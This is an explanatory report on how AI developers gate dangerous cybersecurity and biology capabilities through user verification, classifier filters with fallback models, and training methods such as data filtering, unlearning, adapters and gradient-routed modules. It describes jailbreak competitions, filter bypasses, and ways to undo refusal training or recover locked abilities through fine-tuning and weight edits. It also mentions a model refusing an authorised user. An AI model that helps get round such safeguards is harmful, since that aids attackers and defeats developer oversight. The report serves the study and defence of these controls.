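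Banks also have information and powers that AI developers lack. A bank can watch money move through an account and sometimes freeze the account. An AI developer can see a user request an exploit, but can't see what the user does with it or take it back. International standards also require banks to identify the people who ultimately own or control a company. Anthropic's published list of the information it asks for includes a company's name, address and registration number but not its owners, so Anthropic may learn less about a front company than a bank would.

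When checks are expensive and mistakes bring penalties, some banks drop whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, instead of judging them one by one. AI developers could come to treat independent researchers the same way, because each one takes time to check and brings in little revenue.

### Who is shut out

Independent researchers can get approval for defensive work, but neither company lets them apply as individuals for its offensive tiers. *Asymmetry by Design* estimates that there may be tens of thousands of skilled independent researchers. The framework proposes that an independent body could accredit individuals as qualified experts. It might judge skill better than an AI company can, and would have no reason to turn away a researcher who works for one of the company's competitors.

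Small firms are at a disadvantage because many of the accepted proofs depend on size or age. A consultant who works alone cannot supply two certified testers, and a firm founded six months ago cannot show a year-old registration. Either could qualify if the firm is credited by name for reporting a flaw. That route rewards firms that find new flaws in widely used products but does little for those that check clients' networks for known weaknesses, though that work may be just as useful to the clients.

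Other people lack the right documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts physical photo IDs from most governments but rejects digital IDs, temporary paper documents, student cards and expired IDs. A refugee or someone waiting for a new passport may therefore fail the check despite being no more likely to attack anyone. OpenAI's programme is unavailable in some regions, and its age limit excludes teenagers who find flaws as a hobby.

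### What applicants reveal about themselves and their work

An applicant gives up some privacy by showing an identity document and by letting the developer keep records of their work. TechRadar reported in April that Anthropic's identity checks had made some users worry about how the company might store and use their data.

Anthropic says it collects only the data it needs and does not train models on it. A contractor, Persona, stores the images of IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them, so there are fewer places from which someone could steal them. But a record linking a person's name to an application for restricted security tools still exists, and the law may require Anthropic to disclose it.

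Records of a user's work may be more sensitive than the user's ID. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for access. A security tester's chats could describe a client's defences and unfixed flaws, which would greatly help an attacker who stole the chats. Some testers may also have promised their clients not to share such details.

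Some organisations are already exempt from data retention and can keep that exemption for internal work in the programme. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems that they control. Both arrangements favour organisations over individuals. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that competition could push developers to monitor too little, because defenders may prefer whichever company monitors them least.

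### Help without direct access

Neither developer presents its checks as sufficient. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that asking applicants for more identification and information about their work will not prevent all misuse, but argues that doing so reduces misuse when combined with other safeguards. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI can tolerate a few malicious users if other safeguards limit what each can do.

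Anthropic mainly addresses the problem of exclusion by letting people benefit from a model without using it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a business customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts Mythos, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

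In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source projects, and in October it began offering them free, regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI puts more emphasis on access. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services.

Finished results, such as suggested patches, are most useful to people who own or maintain software. A volunteer maintainer can review and install a patch without a certificate or a registered company. Finished results are less useful to a self-employed tester, who may need the exploit itself to prove to a client that a flaw is dangerous.

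## Enforcing tiers with filters, fallback models and permissive versions

After a developer approves a user, its servers have to apply the right permissions to each of that user's requests. They do this with account settings, safety classifiers and, in some cases, a separate version of the model.

### One request from login to answer

Suppose a programmer asks for an exploit so that she can check whether her repair of a known flaw worked. A hosted system handles her request in roughly four steps:

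1. It identifies her account and the organisation or project that the account belongs to.
2. It looks up the account's tier and checks whether any extra permissions are switched on.
3. Classifiers screen the request, and they can also screen the answer as the model writes it.
4. She gets the answer, a refusal, or an answer from a fallback model, a less capable model that takes over when a classifier blocks the main one.

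Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains how the company built the third step for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, also a trained language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Running the probe on all traffic takes little compute because it uses numbers the main model has already computed, and the slower classifier has to read only the traffic the probe flags.

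If the programmer asks Fable 5 for an exploit, the classifiers should block her request. Claude Opus 4.8 then responds, and she sees a notice about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse. If her company has Red Team Access and she uses Mythos, Anthropic relaxes the block on writing exploits and she gets the exploit. A request for ransomware stays blocked in both cases.

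A fallback model makes mistaken blocks less disruptive, because someone with a harmless question still gets an answer from a good model. The protection comes from the difference in ability between the two models. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers caught cybersecurity tasks so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8, and the company concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no extra help. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough for everyone to use. The weaker model can also be easier to attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the later Fable 5.1 came while the fallback model was answering.

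### Why approval alone changes nothing

When OpenAI approves an organisation, the new permissions are off by default, and someone has to turn them on at two levels. First, an administrator enables Daybreak for particular employees, or for particular projects if the organisation connects its own software to OpenAI's models. Then the permission has to be on for the request itself. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user turns on a switch before sending the request. In software that calls the model directly, the programmer names the access programme in a field of the request.

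A company might use OpenAI's models both to help its security team analyse malware and to run a customer chatbot on its public website. If approval covered everything the company sent, any website visitor could ask the chatbot for an exploit and get fewer refusals. OpenAI therefore tells such companies to enable Daybreak only for internal projects. This separation also limits the damage from a stolen key, the secret code that lets software use an account, because a key from the chatbot project doesn't carry the security team's permissions.

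The switch changes the safeguards but not the model. A team that selects Daybreak Red still has to ask for GPT-6 Cyber by name, get separate approval for it, and send its requests from network addresses on OpenAI's list.

These settings can hinder honest users. An analyst who forgets to turn on the switch during an attack gets the standard refusals and may think her approval has failed. The switch also doesn't check the task, and a user can leave it on all day, so the classifiers and the model's training still have to catch work that her tier doesn't allow.

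### Where the filter draws its line

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026 after a suspension, it published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Attack tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
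| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching known flaws, reading security logs | Allow |

Anthropic said it would block the high-risk group until it could limit access to "known good actors". The tiers it introduced in October provide that limit.

The blocks in the low-risk group are deliberate, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls them a "safety margin." The classifiers also stop requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request is less likely to get through by looking almost harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor bypass of the filter may then give a user access only to tasks in the margin, not to the dangerous ones.

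The rule about finding flaws was hard to apply, because a filter would have to judge how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. Fable 5.1, released in September, has a simpler rule. Anyone may look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers block searches in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software, and attackers often don't. The new rule still blocks some honest work, such as checking a purchased program whose maker keeps the source code secret.

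### A removable filter or a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in how they give approved users more capabilities. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Anthropic removes some of the classifiers for Mythos users. OpenAI also relaxes its filters for approved users, but it trains a separate permissive model as well, because relaxing the filters does little for advanced attack work. General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol still refuse nearly all such requests because of their training.

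Because the filter is removable, Anthropic needs to train only one model and can offer both versions on the same day. It still has to pay for screening all traffic and for people to improve the filters. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Developers have to train, test, host and eventually retire a permissive model. OpenAI released its permissive model GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks after GPT-5.5 and will remove it from its developer service in February 2027. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's newest permissive model was GPT-6 Cyber, although its general models had reached the GPT-6.2 series.

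Filters can be more selective than a permissive model. Anthropic can lift the biology filter for a vaccine researcher and leave the cybersecurity filter in place, or relax one category of task and not another. Training a model to refuse less in cybersecurity changes its behaviour across the field, so other safeguards have to enforce any finer distinctions. But filters also mistakenly flag tasks outside their field. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed computer commands, because unrelated tasks triggered the cybersecurity filters. A separate permissive model doesn't cause such mistakes for other users, though the general model's own safeguards may.

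The designs also fail differently. Anyone with an account can try to get past Fable's filters, and someone who succeeds can use a model as capable as Mythos. But Anthropic can retrain a filter without changing the model. In June, the US government restricted the model after a report of a bypass. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

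A member of the public can't reach a permissive model by fooling a filter, because their account has no access to it. The danger comes from approved users who are dishonest or whose accounts are stolen, because the model they can use refuses very little. OpenAI therefore required individuals using its most permissive models to adopt logins that resist phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. Mythos has much the same weakness, because some of the filters have been removed for its users.

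### What the launch figures for Fable 5 cover

On launch day, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switched to the fallback model in under 5% of sessions. The figure came from the company's own early data and predates both use by the general public and the stricter classifier from June.

As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is an upper limit on how often the filters interrupted honest work. It is also an average over all users, so a security analyst may see the fallback model every day while a novelist may never see it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the filters as quite sensitive, based on examples users posted online at launch.

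Whether a 5% fallback rate is too high depends on the alternative. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that Anthropic was never going to give everyone the unfiltered model, so without the filters people would have had Opus 4.8 all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good argument for most users, but a weak one for someone who works entirely in a blocked field, because she gets Opus 4.8 for that work either way.

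The figure of more than 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak comes from a public competition that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, which paid people for breaking the safeguards. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

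Anthropic cautions that participants could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, though a real attacker might do both. It also notes that the private competition was short and that its identity checks limited the number of attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the final safeguards on Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they sometimes got it through several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

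Another outside partner found that Fable 5 answered none of the harmful single-turn questions it was asked, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The two results are consistent because the published jailbreaks had stopped working, but specialists could still develop a new one within hours.

Anthropic also used its own automated attacker, which could run the model for up to 400 turns on each task and return to an earlier point when it was blocked. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. The tasks were mostly short and simple, so the 5% doesn't show how often a complete real attack would succeed.

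In a test of exploit writing where nobody tried to evade the filters, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts but took an average of 27 turns to do so. In a 300-turn attempt, that would be before most of the work was done, but the filters may still let the early part through, and a short attempt may finish before they act.

### Figures for the newer models

The most detailed later results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which reports that the model's filters wrongly blocked less than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break as Fable 5.

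Three outside firms, all working under contract or in partnership with Anthropic, also tested it:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end with one, but a weaker second model had supplied the critical parts.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
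- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. It also tried 24 pieces of code with known flaws and produced no working exploit.

Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak in Fable 5.1. The term comes from a 0-to-4 scale that the company drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than they could get elsewhere, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to turn into an attack, and is easier to find. Scores reflect the danger at a given time. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021, would have been serious that year, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's finding therefore doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

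Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current pair in November. The two models' scores differ by 0.7 points on a test of scientific work, which measures lost performance, not resistance to attack. This gap is much smaller than the 5.1 points that Fable 5.1 lost, but the two tests contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the filters improved.

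### How small errors add up over a long session

A model that works as an agent may take hundreds of steps on one job, and the classifiers screen them all. Let *p* be the chance that the filter wrongly flags a harmless step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken flag in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
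| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 77.8% |

The bottom row uses the rate at which earlier Anthropic filters wrongly refused requests. Users would barely notice refusals at that rate in a short chat, but they would interrupt more than three quarters of 300-step jobs.

The launch figure can also be used to estimate the rate per step. If 5% of sessions contain a flag, the rate is about 0.5% per step when every session has 10 steps and about 0.05% when every session has 100. Even at the lower rate, a 1,000-step job would have a 40% chance of being interrupted. A per-session figure is therefore of little use for predicting interruptions in long jobs unless the developer also publishes session lengths.

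Real filter errors cluster around certain kinds of work. Someone who writes network software may trigger the filter repeatedly, while someone who writes a cookbook never does. At the same average error rate, clustered errors would interrupt fewer sessions than independent errors would, but they would interrupt each affected session many times.

The same arithmetic makes long attacks harder. If a filter catches 10% of harmful steps, an attack that needs 20 harmful steps has about a 12% chance of getting them all through (0.9 to the power of 20). If the filter catches 90%, the chance is practically zero. This helps explain why the UK institute's testers got single answers within hours but couldn't reliably complete a long attack. Retries help the attacker, though. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices the failures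 and closes the account.

### Wybitul's proposal to combine verification and filters

Wybitul proposed in 2025 that developers combine checks on a model's answers with checks on its users. Experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user needs for each. As the model writes an answer, a classifier would determine its category, and the system would look up whether the user has the required proof.

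In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Laboratory instructions for editing genes require an identity check. The check would cost under $2 per user and would mainly deter misuse and leave a record. Details about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. A user without the right proof would see a message saying which proof she needs. If the classifier is unsure, the system could give the answer but record more of the conversation, or have someone review the answer first.

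Wybitul considers three ways to build the classifier. A developer could train a separate model for each set of permissions. This is hard to defeat because the withheld knowledge isn't in the model, but it might require dozens of models. The developer could instead put each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of one model, an idea nobody had tested for this purpose. Or the developer could put filters around a shared model, which is closest to what Anthropic now does. But filters have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they screen, and attackers can exploit the difference.

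The paper's title claims that access controls "will solve" the dual-use dilemma. The claim holds up best for wrongful refusals, since approved testers can now get exploits that the same companies refuse to everyone else. But the developer has to make verification available when it starts filtering. When Fable 5 launched, its filters covered most of biology, but the programme for biologists had not yet opened, so even a researcher with excellent credentials could not submit them for verification.

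The claim is weaker for attackers who split a dangerous question into ordinary ones. Verification stops them only if the ordinary questions fall into a restricted category, and Wybitul concedes that harmless work may require answers to every one of them. The developer then has to either restrict knowledge that many people use or let attackers keep using this method.

His system also checks the user and the topic but not the target, a gap that matters more for attacks on computer networks than for questions about proteins.

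Combining two imperfect checks can also give attackers two ways in. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of passing verification and an independent 12% chance of getting past the filter without it. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.88, or about 21%. Even a perfect filter would lower that chance only to 10%, because the attacker could still get in through verification.

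## Building models whose abilities can be switched off

A filter can block a model's answers, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model, so Fable's parameters contain all of Mythos's abilities. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers and refusal training both leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it.

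The problem is worst when a copy of the model leaves the developer's control. A thief who copies the model's weights (its parameters) doesn't have to run the classifiers, and neither does a customer or foreign partner with a copy on its own machines. Refusal training stays in the weights, but *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) describes two quick ways to undo it. An attacker can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), or find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to remove it.

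Removing a model's safeguards does not unlock an ability the model lacks. The difficulty is keeping an ability out of the public model while still giving approved users access to it at a reasonable cost.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The most direct method is data filtering, in which a developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole documents or only the medical tokens (words and pieces of words). For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology than removing documents.

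The effect of filtering grew with model size. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also trained it to refuse medical questions. It learned this better than an unfiltered model did, so filtering had not stopped it from recognising such questions, as it might have.

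Knowledge that has been filtered out is also hard to restore. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading method of removing knowledge after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering greatly reduced knowledge related to biological threats with little effect on general knowledge. Against attackers who could only send prompts, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity breaks down when it starts a harmful answer.

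Most leading developers already do some basic filtering of their training data, according to Rathi and Radford. But a model trained without virology data is of little use to a vaccine researcher, so the developer has to train another one for her. Each capability profile, meaning the set of abilities switched on for a given user, needs its own training run. Four sensitive subjects that can each be on or off produce 16 profiles, which require 16 runs.

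### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods edit a trained model to remove chosen knowledge. They cost far less than a new training run, and a developer can use them after a test reveals a dangerous ability. But models use the same parameters for many subjects, so an edit may hide the knowledge without removing it, or damage related skills.

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tried to remove skill in the programming language Perl from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, while keeping its skill in Python and Bash. In all five runs, editing one layer removed enough of the Perl skill without too much other damage. However, fine-tuning on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill in all five edited models.

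Editing all 36 layers was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In most of the runs that the researchers tried to stop at the right moment, the model lost too much of its ability in Bash before it had lost enough of its ability in Perl.

An edited model may also keep facts that one kind of test misses. In experiments on geography, the deepest edits cut accuracy to between 47% and 60% when the models ranked possible completions of a sentence. When the researchers instead asked whether each completion was correct, yes or no, the models picked the true answer every time.

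Developers also need to test the copy they will release. They usually round the weights before release to save memory, and rounding can erase small edits. In early Perl runs, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models during training. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning by itself cannot yet justify releasing an open-weight model.

### Training an add-on later

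A developer can instead train one model on data with sensitive subjects filtered out, then teach each subject to a separate add-on. A common type is the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model's calculations while the original weights stay fixed. Approved users get the model with the add-on, and everyone else gets the model alone, which never learned the subject.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters with filtering on four subjects. Adapters came close to the results of five separately filtered models, using the same computing power as one ordinary training run. But when the researchers switched on all four adapters at once, performance fell in every subject. Adapters may also be too small to absorb a subject with a very large amount of training text.

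An approved customer who receives an add-on as a file can pass it on to others. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an adapter for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 1.9 gigabytes, which is easy to copy. A developer can prevent this by keeping the add-on only on its own servers, but then customers can't run the full model themselves.

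### Passwords and secret keys

In a password-locked model, the ability stays in the weights, but the model has learned to use it only when the prompt contains a password. This adds little to the cost of training but gives little protection against someone who has the weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow range of tasks. Attackers without demonstrations could often recover it by rewarding good answers, but less reliably.

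Some developers may put the password in the model's written instructions and ask the model to check it. This check can also fail for honest users. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), GPT-4o refused to reveal a piece of information to a user who had given the correct phrase. A hosted service doesn't need the model to check a password, because it already checks the user's account.

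El Feghali and colleagues build the restriction into the model's weights. Their secret key is a list of parts of the network to swap with each other, covering about 5% of the parameters. The published model works normally without the key. Making the swaps rearranges the same weights into a different network that has learned the restricted ability. The developer has to train both arrangements from the start, which takes about 5% more computation.

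The researchers tested this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. Knowing up to 90% of the key barely helped. They also fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, and it still recalled none of the others.

The biographies make this test easy to pass, because knowing one invented person's job doesn't help a model infer another's. But a few examples of a skill can help a model perform the whole skill, as they did with the password-locked models. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of security and tested only a few attacks. A leaked key would also be a permanent problem, because the developer can't change the lock on copies that people have already downloaded.

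### How GRAM separates knowledge during training

Roland and colleagues, mostly from the research company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a way to keep each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of one model, as Wybitul had suggested. They published the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in July 2026.

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other words in the text, and then an MLP processes the result for each word. GRAM keeps the ordinary MLP as a core and adds several smaller MLPs beside it, one for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, each of these modules was a tenth as wide as the core.

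The layer adds together the outputs of the core and of whichever modules are on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the MLP part of the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the corresponding part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module and the only module on, the formula reduces to E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in).

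The modules specialise because of how the developer trains them. After a model tries to predict a batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would have reduced the error. The program normally uses the gradient to update every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to make chosen data update only chosen parts of a network. GRAM uses labels on the training text to apply this method to whole subjects.

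The table shows the settings from the main experiment, with virology as the example. "Core" here also includes attention and the model's other shared parameters.

| Batch | Parts used to predict | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text, about 80% of batches | Core | Core |
| General text, about 20% of batches | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology text, about half of batches | Core and virology module | Virology module |
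| Virology text, the other half | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |

Training with the random modules makes the core work well whether or not a module is on. The core also trains on half of the virology batches, so the separation is deliberately incomplete. This makes the model better at virology when the virology module is on, but the model also keeps more of that ability when the module is off.

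The developer's server keeps the core on and sets *m* to 1 for each subject that the user may access. A vaccine laboratory could have virology on and cybersecurity off. Four modules give 16 such capability profiles from one training run. The developer can delete the unwanted modules from any copy that will leave its servers.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues measure each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Equal differences in loss can mean very different things for different subjects, so they convert it into a compute ratio:

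compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to reach this loss ÷ training steps it needs to reach its own final loss

Suppose an ordinary model's loss on virology text after *s* steps is 8 × *s*^(−0.15), and it trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is about 2.01. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.31, which the ordinary model reached after about 4,000 steps. The GRAM model's compute ratio is therefore 4,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4.

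The model's loss is only about 15% higher, even though its ratio has fallen by 60% to 0.4, because small improvements late in training take a lot of compute. A ratio of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 40% as much virology. Even a model that has never seen a subject has a ratio above zero, because knowing English helps it predict any English text, so the best comparison is with a filtered model.

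### From children's stories to virology

Roland and colleagues first trained models with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules. The table shows the average compute ratios before and after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

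| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM gave almost the same results as filtering, both before and after fine-tuning. The filtered models had no hidden knowledge of the topic to recover, but they also improved during fine-tuning, so some of the rise in every row is new learning. Fine-tuning brought the unlearned models back almost to the level of an ordinary model.

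The models' stories show the same effect. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. GRAM continued the story with a small alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

In the test on stories, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones when the core never learned from sensitive text. When it always did, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04. A developer can therefore make removal more complete by keeping the core from learning from sensitive text, but approved users then get a weaker model.

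In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens in each of four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. GRAM again came close to filtering on both kept and removed subjects. Unlike the adapters, its modules worked well together. Virology performance was just as good with all four modules on as with only the virology module on.

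To test how easily the knowledge returned, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from a removed subject. They trained for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. The knowledge was about as hard to restore with GRAM as with filtering, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning.

The experiment had five profiles, one with no sensitive subjects and four with one sensitive subject each. Filtering needed a separate training run for each profile, while GRAM needed one run for all five. The reduction depends on how many profiles a developer would otherwise train separately, so with two profiles GRAM would halve the number of runs. GRAM doesn't reduce training compared with today's practice of training one model and putting filters around it. Its four modules increase the size of the MLP part of the model by 40%, although a profile with one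 subject uses only a quarter of the added size.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM and filtering both depend on knowing which training text is sensitive. Roland and colleagues tested what happens when some of that information is missing by removing the labels from half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. The filtered and adapter models treated unlabelled text as general text, so they learned the sensitive subjects from it. GRAM used and updated every module on unlabelled text.

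The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The researchers think that once a module begins to specialise in virology, it also picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

This may be GRAM's most useful advantage, since nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But real labelling mistakes aren't random, because a classifier is more likely to miss an unusual document than a typical one. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future research.

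### What changes with larger models

The researchers also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training text for the larger ones. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, and fine-tuning restored less.

Part of the second trend comes from the test's design. The researchers always fine-tuned on 512 sequences, while the training data grew a hundredfold. Those sequences equal about 22% of the text on each sensitive subject in the smallest model's training set, but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. The attacker in the test therefore became relatively weaker as the model grew.

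At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better than expected on virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they processed batches at that size, and believe that suitable settings would again produce a result similar to filtering's. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, but the danger depends on a model's absolute ability. Larger models with virology removed were still better at virology than smaller ones. A very large model could therefore retain enough knowledge to be dangerous even with a module off.

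### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

GRAM has to be part of training from the beginning, so it can't be used on existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called REX that moves knowledge around within a model that has already been trained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

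REX adds eight new experts to each layer. During further training, text about the dangerous subject updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light round of unlearning to reduce any dangerous knowledge that remains. Approved users get the version that keeps the new experts.

The researchers tested REX on three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters. The table shows that model's scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, where guessing would give 25%.

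| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9% | 43.2% |
| New experts removed, with clean-up | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| Cleaned model, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then removed | 42.8% | 27.3% |
| Cleaned model, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 35.9% |

The researchers fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The biology score of a model treated with a standard unlearning method still rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. Jin and colleagues compare this with REX's 42.8%, which applies when a developer finishes training the model before removing the experts.

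Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% in the last row is a better guide to what would happen if a customer fine-tuned it. A malicious user would train on biology directly. REX still did better than unlearning alone, but ordinary fine-tuning without the experts undid about 60% of the removal in biology.

### Where switchable abilities would help

Anthropic said in July that it had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. Roland and colleagues warn that using it in production would take significant engineering and add complexity that developers may want to avoid. They measured how well models predict text but didn't test how well the models perform tasks, or what happens when a developer later trains a GRAM model to follow instructions. The REX results suggest that a separation can survive some of this later training,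 but the researchers trained only on example answers and not with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

If GRAM works in large models, the clearest benefit would be for hosted models. A member of the public who got past every filter would still reach a model with little of the restricted knowledge. Customers could also fine-tune a hosted model without restoring the removed module.

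Switching off modules would offer less protection against theft. The developer's servers need the full model to serve approved users, so a thief who copied it would get every module. The developer could lower the risk by keeping the full model in a few well-protected places and sending only copies with some modules removed elsewhere.

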